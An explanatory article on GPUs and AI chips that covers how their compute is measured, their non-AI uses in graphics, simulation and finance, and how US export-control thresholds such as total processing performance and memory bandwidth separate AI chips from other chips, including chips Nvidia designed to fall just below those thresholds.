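# Regulating GPUs and other AI chips: their other uses, the least compute that useful AI needs, and the cost of controls

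## What a GPU is and how its compute is measured

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers designed the first ones to draw pictures on computer screens, and GPUs still do that in nearly every PC and games console. They have also become the main chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies train and run AI models on them in data centres that hold thousands of GPUs. Because of this second use, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and some researchers want much stricter limits on who may buy or rent such chips anywhere.

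"AI chip" covers data-centre GPUs and other processors whose main purpose is to train or run AI models. A "chip control" is any rule on who may make, buy, hold or use chips. "Compute" means computing power, or the total amount of calculation a task takes.

### Why one kind of chip suits both pictures and neural networks

The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer works through a sequence of instructions as fast as it can, and can run a few tens of sequences in parallel. A GPU runs thousands at once, each more slowly. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its programming guide attributes this difference to GPUs devoting a larger share of their transistors to arithmetic, and a smaller share to storing data close at hand and controlling the order of work. The GPU's design is an advantage when a task applies the same step to many separate pieces of data and no piece has to wait for another.

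Drawing a three-dimensional scene is a task of this kind. The scene is a collection of points, and to turn it a computer multiplies the coordinates of every point by a small grid of numbers, called a matrix. The computer then works out a colour for each of the millions of pixels on the screen. Early graphics chips had separate fixed circuits for each of these stages. *Graphics and Computing GPUs* describes how designers made the circuits programmable one by one, then merged them into a single array of identical processors that could run any stage. (Nickolls and Kirk, who wrote it, were both senior chip architects at Nvidia, the largest GPU company.) Such an array was no longer limited to graphics, and in 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for any calculation.

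Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need much the same arithmetic. A network consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. To produce each number in its output, a layer of the network multiplies every number in its input by a parameter and adds up the products, using different parameters for each output number. This is matrix multiplication again, with thousands of rows instead of four. According to the course slides *Scaling on GPUs*, matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in BERT, an early language model from Google, but only about 60% of the running time. Much of the rest is spent on steps with little arithmetic, in which the chip mainly moves data.

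AI chips are usually compared with the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022, and analysts often state the size of a data centre in "H100-equivalents". According to Nvidia (2022), the H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, with 16,896 general arithmetic cores and 528 "tensor cores", which only multiply small matrices and add up the results. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, date tensor cores to 2017, when each could multiply two four-by-four matrices in one tick of the chip's clock. The H100 has little capacity for graphics, since only two of its 66 clusters of cores can run graphics programs.

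### Speed and precision

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal ("floating-point") numbers, and it measures an amount of work. FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures speed. A chip's advertised speed is its number of arithmetic units, multiplied by the operations each unit does per clock tick and the number of ticks per second. Dive into Deep Learning's *Hardware*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card, as an example. The card has 16,384 arithmetic units, each unit does two operations per tick (a multiplication and an addition), and the clock ticks 2.52 billion times a second, which makes 82.6 trillion FLOP/s.

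Speed depends heavily on precision, the number of bits that represent each number. The H100's general cores reach 67 trillion FLOP/s at 32 bits, while its tensor cores reach 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed, and it also halves the memory the numbers take up. AI can use low precision, from 4 to 16 bits, but much scientific simulation needs 64 bits, where the H100 reaches at most 67 trillion FLOP/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 64-bit performance in Nvidia's top chips has fallen since its peak in the H100. The main legal measure in the US export rules, total processing performance, multiplies speed by bit length, which gives about 15,800 for the H100 at either 8 or 16 bits.

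Nvidia's specification table for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, twice the figures above. The doubling assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only if at least two in every four numbers are zero. So 1,979 trillion can be the H100's 16-bit speed with sparsity or its 8-bit speed without it, and confusing them causes a twofold error. Even the lower figures are maximums. *All About Rooflines*, part of the online book *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, estimates that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of them.

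### Memory and the links between chips

What a chip is good for also depends on how much data its memory holds, how fast data moves between memory and the arithmetic units (memory bandwidth), and how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips nearby. Dive into Deep Learning compares the H100 with the B200, a later Nvidia data-centre chip, and with two gaming cards. The arithmetic speeds exclude sparsity, and the link speeds are for one direction only.

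| | H100 | B200 | RTX 4090 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 165 | 210 |
| Trillion FLOP/s, 8-bit | 1,979 | 4,500 | 330 | 419 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 180 | 24 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 450 | 900 | up to 32 | up to 64 |
| Power (watts) | 700 | 1,000 | 450 | 575 |

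Bandwidth matters because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A small model with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 gigabytes. On an RTX 4090, reading the parameters takes 2.2 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.012 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. An operator can make more use of them by serving many people at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once and compute a token for each person.

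Anyone who wants to regulate chips by speed should know that all four chips generate text for a single user at a similar rate, about 40 to 55 tokens a second, when each runs the largest ordinary model that fits in its memory. This is because memory size and bandwidth have grown roughly in step across the four chips. The more expensive chips can run larger models and serve more users at once.

Links matter most in training, when many chips work on one job and must pool their results after every step. For the same billion-parameter model, the chips must move 4 gigabytes per step. This takes less than 0.005 seconds over the B200's links, but at least 0.17 seconds on gaming cards, which have no direct link and pass the data through the host computer. Compared with the RTX 4090, the H100 is six times as fast at 16 bits and has a little over three times the memory, but its links are at least fourteen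 times as fast. A warehouse of gaming cards is therefore a much poorer substitute for an AI data centre than you would expect from its total FLOP/s, at least for training a single large model in the usual way.

### Training, inference and the factor of six

Training makes a model from data. The training program feeds in text, the model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts every parameter slightly to improve its predictions. Running the finished model is called inference.

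A rule of thumb gives the cost of training:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* is short. To make a prediction, the chip uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs 2 FLOP per parameter. To learn from the error, it has to work out how the error would change with each parameter, and also how it would change with each layer's inputs, so that the correction can travel back to the layer before. Each of these is another matrix multiplication of the same size, which adds 4. Inference needs only the first part, 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

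EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide from an open-source AI research group, calculates the same C from hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each actually reaches and the seconds they run. A regulator who knows C and any two of those numbers can work out the third. Training Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* puts the training time at 44 days on 8,960 of Google's AI chips, if they run at 40% of peak speed. At the same 40%, a single H100 would need about 500 years, and a thousand H100s about six months.

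For inference, this model takes 140 billion FLOP per token, which an H100 can do in a tiny fraction of a second, though at 16 bits each the parameters take up 140 gigabytes and need two H100s to hold them. The model has to generate about 45 trillion tokens before running it has used as much compute as training it did. A popular service can reach that total, but a single user with a downloaded copy never will, so a limit that constrains training may hardly affect someone who only wants to run a model.

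The rule has exceptions. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count towards N. The rule also leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which in a large model makes up most of the arithmetic once a text is longer than roughly 64,000 tokens.

Developers spend so much on C because a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow, a pattern that OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) made well known. A developer with a fixed budget can still choose between a larger model and more data, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines why two influential studies disagreed about the best split. Either way, more compute predictably makes a model better at predicting text, but the curve does not show at what point a model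 becomes dangerous.

### Who makes the chips

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia designs over 90% of the GPUs that data centres buy. Its American rivals AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in performance but taken little of its market share, and Google designs its own AI chips. Nvidia outsources the manufacturing of its processors. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the H100 on a production process adapted for Nvidia, and relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. In China, Huawei designs the leading domestic AI chips, the Ascend series, and relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

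Few firms are involved because each step takes years of accumulated skill and a great deal of money; a leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars. The chips are also unusually hard to make. The H100 is nearly as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 square millimetres, and a stray defect is more likely to ruin a larger chip. Software protects Nvidia's lead in design, because programmers have written for CUDA since 2006 and moving their work to another company's chips takes time. These conditions may not last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the window in which concentrated manufacturing makes controls feasible is already narrowing.

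### The argument for controlling chips

Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas an AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and ideas for better training methods spread in papers and conversation. Ansari names three properties that make compute attractive to regulators. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity; excludable, because a government can deny someone chips; and quantifiable, because FLOP can be counted and give a rough proxy for what a model can do.

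Whether governments should act on this turns on three practical questions. Can the law tell AI chips apart from other chips? How little compute is enough for the AI work that matters? And what do controls cost, and whom? The supporters' case, written out as an argument, has five premises:

1. Dangerous AI needs a large amount of compute.
2. Regulators can separate the chips that provide it from ordinary ones.
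3. Governments can restrict the supply of those chips.
4. Sellers and cloud companies can identify the people who use them.
5. The benefits of the controls exceed their costs.

Few supporters would state the argument this bluntly, and it can survive some weakness in its middle premises. If the danger really does require tens of thousands of chips, smuggling a few per cent of the supply weakens premise 3 but doesn't refute it. The argument tolerates less weakness in premise 1. Ansari counts more efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites among the main threats to compute-based governance. The first lowers the compute a given model needs, and the second makes that compute harder to find.

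The premises are also in tension with one another. If the dangerous work needs only a few dozen chips, a limit strict enough to prevent it would have to cover small clusters and perhaps even gaming cards. Premise 2 would then fail because there would be no line to draw, premise 4 would require checks on millions of ordinary buyers, and the costs in premise 5 would fall on people who have nothing to do with AI.

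## What GPUs do besides AI

In export law, a dual-use product has both civilian and military uses. GPUs are also dual-use in the sense that the same chip can do AI work and other kinds of work. Both kinds of work can be civilian or military. A chatbot is civilian AI, and software that picks out targets for a drone is military AI. A weather forecast is a civilian simulation, but El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer in the United States, mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The second premise of the case for chip controls is that regulators can separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Even if they did this perfectly, both groups of chips would still have civilian and military users.

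### Games, film and other pictures

A game that shows 60 pictures a second has 16.7 milliseconds to draw each one. At 4K resolution each picture has 8.3 million pixels, so the card colours about 500 million pixels a second, mostly with 32-bit arithmetic. Gaming cards have dedicated circuits for turning triangles into pixels and for tracing rays of light, but the H100 has no ray-tracing circuits. A game runs on a single card, so it wouldn't benefit from fast links to other cards.

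Film renderers trace hundreds or thousands of light paths for each pixel and can spend hours on one frame. A scene may need more memory than a gaming card has, which is one reason many studios still render on CPUs. Each frame is a separate job, so a studio can render a film on thousands of machines with ordinary network connections.

Engineers and architects use workstation cards, which are like gaming cards but with more memory, to rotate and inspect detailed 3D models. Hospitals use similar cards in scanners. A CT scanner takes X-ray pictures from about a thousand angles, and its computer adds up what every picture contributes at each of more than 100 million points in the body. This takes over 100 billion steps, but they are simple and independent, so one card can do them in seconds.

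Video encoding barely uses a GPU's general arithmetic cores. Gaming cards have a small separate circuit for it, but the H100 can only decode video in hardware, not encode it.

Cryptocurrency miners once bought a large share of gaming cards. Bitcoin miners had moved to single-purpose chips by about 2013, but Ethereum's designers chose a calculation whose speed depends on memory bandwidth, which suited gaming cards. Miners bought so many that Nvidia wrote firmware to slow mining on its cards. Most of the demand disappeared in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped relying on miners.

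### Simulation and finance

Weather and fluid models divide the air or water into a grid of cells and update each cell from its neighbours at each time step. The chip does only a little arithmetic for each number it reads, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth. A large grid also has to be split across many chips, which exchange the values along the edges of their sections after every step. Rounding errors can build up over a long run, so models have traditionally used 64-bit arithmetic to limit them. Some models now use lower precision. For example, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts moved its main forecasts to 32 bits in 2021.

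Supercomputers can run this kind of work at a small fraction of their advertised speed. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest machines, ranks them by how fast they solve a large set of equations at 64 bits. El Capitan reaches 1.8 exaflops (1.8 billion billion FLOP/s) on that test. On HPCG, a test with memory demands closer to those of a grid simulation, it reaches 0.017 exaflops, about 1% of its TOP500 speed, according to the Russian publisher Открытые системы, in *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026). Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, has a quarter of El Capitan's TOP500 speed but reaches 0.016 exaflops on HPCG, because its CPUs have fast memory.

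Molecular simulations calculate the forces between atoms, move every atom a tiny step and repeat. With steps of two millionths of a billionth of a second, simulating a microsecond of a protein's motion takes 500 million steps. Each step depends on the one before, so adding chips helps only up to a point. Most programs calculate the forces at 32 bits and add them up at higher precision, so gaming cards suit them well. The Folding@home project runs such simulations on volunteers' home computers. Calculations of how electrons behave in a material are much harder to do on gaming cards, since many of them multiply large matrices at 64 bits.

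Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and record the echoes. They then simulate how the waves would travel through a guessed arrangement of rock, and adjust the guess until the simulated echoes match the recorded ones. This usually takes 32-bit arithmetic and a lot of fast memory. The Italian oil company Eni owns HPC6, a supercomputer with AMD GPUs. Günsch's *445.000 im Durchschnitt* lists it as the eighth fastest in the world in November 2026.

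Banks price complicated contracts by simulating many possible market paths at random and averaging the payoffs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so one more correct digit requires a hundred times as many paths. The paths are independent and take up little memory, so the work suits almost any GPU.

### The size of each market

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, lists the remaining $8.2 billion as a single line, "Edge Computing".

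A year earlier, when Nvidia still gave separate figures, GamesBeat put gaming revenue for the quarter at $4.3 billion, about 7.5% of the total. Nvidia reported another $760 million from "professional visualization", which covers design and similar work. The data-centre figure also includes networking equipment and chips for simulation, so it doesn't measure AI alone.

The proportions are very different by number of chips. PC makers and gamers bought 44.8 million graphics boards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie attributes the recent fall to AI demand pushing up memory prices. These figures are only a rough count of gaming GPUs, because they leave out laptops and consoles and include some boards that go to designers or people running AI models at home. Nvidia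 made about 89% of the boards in the third quarter of 2026, AMD 9% and Intel 2%, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*.

Most PCs have no separate board, because the main processor contains a small GPU. With those included, PC makers received 72.8 million GPUs in the same quarter, according to *机构：Q3全球PC GPU出货量达到7280万颗 同比下降5%* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. A rule that applied to all GPUs would cover nearly every personal computer.

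Günsch counts 293 supercomputers in the TOP500 (58.6%) that combine CPUs with accelerators, nearly all of them GPUs, up from 276 six months earlier. Eight of the ten fastest have GPUs. The overall percentage is a poor guide to how widely scientific computing uses GPUs, though, because many machines on the list belong to cloud and telecom companies, mainly in China, and do no real scientific computing (Morgan 2026, *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*).

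### How the designs are parting

For about fifteen years, scientists and AI developers wanted much the same chip. Nvidia added 64-bit units to its GPUs in 2008 for scientists, and AI developers later benefited from the fast memory and the links between chips. Their needs have since diverged. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.4 years between 2007 and 2025. They find that 64-bit speed doubled every 2.1 to 3.8 years, depending on which chips they include, but it has fallen since 2022, which the overall trend doesn't show.

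The table gives speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, without sparsity. The RTX 5090 is a gaming card, and the others are data-centre chips.

| | RTX 5090 (2025) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 67 | 37 | 1.3 |
| 16-bit | 210 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 8-bit | 419 | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 8-bit speed divided by 64-bit speed | 260 | 30 | 120 | 3,500 |

The B300 uses 1,100 watts and is more than ten times as fast as the gaming card at 8-bit arithmetic, but slightly slower at 64-bit. Gaming cards have always been weak at 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the gaming version of one Nvidia generation had two 64-bit units in each cluster of cores, while the data-centre version had 32. With the B300, Nvidia has now chosen to limit 64-bit performance in a top data-centre chip too.

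The reason is space on the chip. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of significant digits it handles. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits and a 16-bit number has 11, so one 64-bit multiplier takes about as much space as 23 of the smaller ones. If AI companies are paying for most of the chips, a designer has good reason to use that space for low-precision multipliers.

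Data-centre chips also use different memory from gaming cards. They have had high-bandwidth memory since 2016, while gaming cards still use a cheaper, slower type. Scientists benefit from the faster memory too. A weather model limited by memory bandwidth may well run faster on a B300 than on an H100 if it needs only 32-bit precision.

The decline in 64-bit performance isn't uniform. Nvidia's Rubin generation, which began shipping in 2026, is back up to 33 trillion FLOP/s, around half the H100's maximum. AMD has kept more 64-bit hardware in its chips than Nvidia. Its newest family has one version for AI and another, the MI430X, with much stronger 64-bit units for scientific centres. The future of such versions depends on a few government laboratories continuing to order them.

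Scientists who need 64-bit arithmetic can keep their H100s longer, buy from AMD, go back to CPUs or rewrite their programs. They also compete for hardware with much richer customers. The November 2026 TOP500 had the fewest new systems in the list's 33 years. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres taking the new hardware.

### Getting 64-bit answers from low-precision units

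Programmers have two main ways around the shortage. One works for large sets of equations. The computer first solves them roughly at low precision, which takes nearly all the computation. It then puts the answer back into the equations at 64 bits, measures how far off it is, solves for a correction and repeats. A few rounds usually bring the answer to full accuracy, unless the equations are so sensitive that the rough solution is useless. According to Открытые системы, El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on a test that allows this method, nine times its speed with 64-bit arithmetic throughout.

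The other way, the Ozaki scheme, multiplies matrices. A program cuts the 53 significant bits of each number into eight slices of about seven bits, small enough for 8-bit hardware. It multiplies the slices on the tensor cores, shifts each result to its proper place, and adds them up. Multiplying eight slices by eight would take 64 multiplications, but 28 affect only digits too small to keep, which leaves 36. The B200 can do 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the scheme could give it up to 4,500 / 36 = 125 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, compared with 37 trillion from its actual 64-bit units.

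Nvidia has built a version of this into its software and advertises 200 trillion FLOP/s for Rubin, six times what the chip's own 64-bit units can do. This helps with the electron calculations described above, which are mostly matrix multiplication. It does little for a fluid model, which does hardly any matrix multiplication and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A matrix that mixes very large and very small numbers also needs more slices to stay accurate, and each extra slice slows the calculation.

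Emulation makes it harder to restrict AI chips without also restricting scientific computing. When science needed 64-bit units and AI didn't, a rule could in principle have exempted chips that were fast at 64-bit arithmetic and slow at 8-bit. The more scientists rely on emulation, the more they need the same low-precision speed that makes a chip good for AI.

### Work that is hard to classify

AI is replacing some simulation. GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while a conventional forecast takes a supercomputer an hour or more. The European Centre has run its own AI model alongside its simulation since February 2025. Weather services still need both, because the AI models learn from decades of past weather that a conventional model helped to reconstruct, and each forecast starts from a similar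 reconstruction of the present. The AI models need little computing by the standards of language models. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 32 chips in about four weeks.

Games now use neural networks too. Nvidia's DLSS software draws a game at low resolution and has a neural network fill in the missing pixels. On recent cards, it can also generate up to five frames for each one the game draws. If the game draws a quarter of the pixels in a sixth of the frames, the network produces 23 of every 24 pixels on the screen. GamesBeat names *Battlefield 6* and *Borderlands 4* among the big releases that use frame generation. Gaming cards need tensor cores, which are AI circuits, to do this, so an AI chip can't be defined as any chip that has such circuits. Gaming cards and data-centre chips still differ greatly in low-precision speed, memory and links to other chips.

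National supercomputers are harder to classify because their operators deliberately serve both groups. Switzerland's Alps, tenth on the TOP500, uses Nvidia chips that combine a CPU with an H100-class GPU. The national weather service runs its forecasts on Alps, and Swiss universities used it to train Apertus, an open language model with up to 70 billion parameters. In the United States, the Department of Energy's new Lux machine ranks 14th and uses AMD's MI355X, a chip designed mainly for AI, as Roach (2026) reports in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*. A regulator would need the operator's job records, not just the chips' specifications, to learn how many hours Alps spent on forecasts and how many on Apertus.

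### Whom a control on data-centre chips would reach

A control on data-centre chips would not directly affect most people who own a GPU. Gamers, designers, hospitals and the remaining cryptocurrency miners use cards that are much slower at low-precision arithmetic and lack fast links between chips. Many molecular biologists and banks that use workstation cards to price contracts would also be unaffected.

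The control would affect scientists whose problems are too large for such cards, including climate modellers, materials researchers, and those who work at oil companies or at the national laboratories that run the machines near the top of the TOP500 list of supercomputers. There are far fewer of them than gamers, but they would have trouble switching to other chips because they need the same memory and links between chips as AI developers. Since they also use the same chips as AI developers, an exemption for them would have to depend on who they are and what they run.

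A control on data-centre chips would not cover all AI work, because anyone with a gaming card can run a small open-weight model. How much this matters depends on what such models can do.

Military simulation can also avoid GPU restrictions by going back to CPUs. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, has no GPUs. Its builders could not get American ones under US export controls, as 翁 (2026) notes in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. It reaches 2.2 exaflops at 64 bits, about a fifth more than El Capitan, and Morgan argues that China has the money and electricity to build more of these simpler large machines for weapons design as well as science. LineShine uses only about 17% more energy than El Capitan for the same amount of 64-bit calculation, based on the power figures in Компьютерное Обозрение's *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026).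 Restricting GPUs would therefore probably slow a rival's weapons simulations much less than its AI.

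## How rules tell an AI chip from other chips

US export law separates AI chips from other chips mainly by speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of products that need a licence for certain destinations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) added category 3A090, which covers AI chips. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023 they have also needed one to supply companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the companies operate, as BIS (2026) pointed out in guidance in May.

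Most other modern processors fall into a looser category, 3A991.p. It starts at 8 trillion operations per second (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022), which many recent phones exceed. Exporters rarely need a licence for such a chip unless it is going to a heavily sanctioned country or a military user.

### Total processing performance

The main test for 3A090 is total processing performance (TPP):

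TPP = 2 × M × b

where M is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, and b is the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. Specification sheets already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP is usually just the advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length. The exporter has to use the theoretical maximum, without sparsity, at whichever precision gives the highest result.

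The H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and using its 16-bit speed instead of its 8-bit speed barely changes the result. Precision matters more for Nvidia's B300. Its 4-bit speed is about three times its 8-bit speed, so its TPP is about 14,000 × 4 = 56,000, compared with 36,000 at 8 bits.

The TPP of a gaming card is easier to get wrong. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion "AI" operations per second, which is its 4-bit speed with sparsity. Halving that to remove sparsity and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of 6,704. Starting from the card's usual 8-bit speed of 419 trillion gives only half that TPP, because that speed applies when the card keeps its running totals at 32 bits, as AI developers often want for accuracy. The card is twice as fast with shorter totals, and TPP is based on the faster speed because only the bit length of the inputs matters.

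As a result, TPP overstates the speed of gaming cards relative to AI chips. The H100 has three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, but it is six times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic with 32-bit totals.

### Why link speed dropped out of the test

The October 2022 version covered chips that scored at least 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, the A100, scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

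Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower links. The A800 was an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second, and the later H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400. Both did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slower links delay training, but programmers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

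In October 2023, BIS (2023) removed link speed from the test and replaced the old list of conditions with two simpler groups, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. Some companies had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the first version. BIS disagreed, but said it was simplifying the calculation anyway. These are the lines it drew:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
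| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The controls on 3A090.b are lighter. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a new licence exception for chips just below the main threshold, under which the exporter notifies the government.

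Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It guards against another workaround, selling the same computing power in smaller chips. If Nvidia split the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, and a customer could put four on one board. But each would still have the H100's density of 19.4, so all four would fall under 3A090.a. Ten equal chips would each have a TPP of 1,583 and would not be covered, though linking that many is slow and expensive.

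Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area. Otherwise a designer could lower the density by attaching a large piece of cheap silicon with older transistors.

### Which chips fall on which side

The table applies these rules to seven Nvidia chips. Speeds are in trillions of 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity and at the fastest setting. The area of the B200, which is made of two large pieces of silicon, is approximate.

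| | Speed | TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 4.8 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | outside 3A090 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 1,600 | 22 | 8 | 3A090.a |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | 1.0 | 3A090.a |
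| RTX 4090D | 588.5 | 4,708 | 609 | 7.7 | 1.0 | outside, as a gaming card |
| RTX 5090 | 838 | 6,704 | 750 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 3A090.a |

Nvidia designed the H20 and the RTX 4090D for China after the 2023 rule, and both fall just below one of its thresholds. The 4090D is an RTX 4090 with 11% fewer arithmetic cores, which brings its TPP under 4,800. Nvidia did the same in the next generation with the RTX 5090D, which has a TPP of 4,750.

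The H20 is close to the best data-centre chip that the 2023 thresholds allow outside 3A090. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more would need a density below 1.6, and therefore an area of over 1,500 square millimetres, which is far more than a lithography machine can expose at once. So a chip made from one piece of silicon has to stay under 2,400. To get close to 2,400 with a density below 3.2, it needs about 750 square millimetres. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on 814 square millimetres. It uses expensive silicon very wastefully, since it is the same size as an H100 but has only 15% of its TPP.

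### Why the H20 is good at inference

Nvidia reduced the H20's computing speed but gave it faster memory than the H100 and kept the full-speed links between chips. Neither memory speed nor link speed affects the chip's category under the 2023 thresholds, but memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a language model generates text.

Llama 3 70B fills 70 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits per parameter. Producing each token for a single user requires reading the whole model, which an H20 can do 57 times per second and an H100 48 times, so the H20 is about a fifth faster. The H20 can serve about 37 users at once before arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

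The H20 also has more memory, 96 gigabytes against 80. A chip has to store intermediate results for every conversation, and with this model a 4,000-token conversation takes about 1.3 gigabytes. Once the model is loaded, one H20 has room for 19 conversations of that length and one H100 has room for seven. With their memory running at maximum speed, the H20 would generate about 800 tokens per second in total and the H100 about 300.

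This comparison understates the H100's relative performance, because operators often spread a model over eight chips, and the parameters then take up a much smaller share of the total memory. On the same assumptions, each H100 in a server of eight produces about 2,300 tokens per second and each H20 about 2,100, so the H20 still delivers over 90% of the H100's output with 15% of its TPP.

The H20 is much worse at tasks that need a lot of arithmetic. Reading a 4,000-token prompt takes it at least 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for the H100. Training this model on a thousand H20s would take more than three years, compared with six months on a thousand H100s. The 2023 test was therefore well suited to limiting the training of large models in China, but it did much less to limit how many people or AI agents a finished model could serve there.

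### The addition of memory bandwidth

The US government acted on this in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or link bandwidth, needed a licence for China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth part of a published rule. It set limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. For chips below both, BIS considers applications to export to China case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, and it presumes that it will refuse the rest. The rule followed President Trump's announcement in December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

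BIS seems to have set the limits to fit two existing products that the rule names, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

If the rule had limited only TPP, Nvidia could have repeated what it did with the H20. It could have switched off half of a B200's arithmetic units, reducing its TPP to 18,000, and kept the full memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. That chip would have been far better than the H200 at generating text.

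The conditions make it even harder to design a chip to fit the limits. The rule covers only products already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A product's shipments to China also can't exceed half its shipments to American customers, so a model made only for China would have a quota of zero. I think these two conditions may do more than the numerical limits to prevent another H20.

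### How large a gap the rules create

Del Sozzo and colleagues also used their data on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs to compare the performance of restricted chips with that of chips that can still be sold to China. They found that the change in policy on the H200 cut the gap from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54.

Both figures match the ratios of the chips' TPPs. The B300's TPP of 56,000 is 23.6 times the H20's 2,368 and 3.54 times the H200's 15,832. At the study's doubling time for 16-bit speed, a 23.6-fold increase takes about six and a half years and a 3.54-fold increase takes about two and a half.

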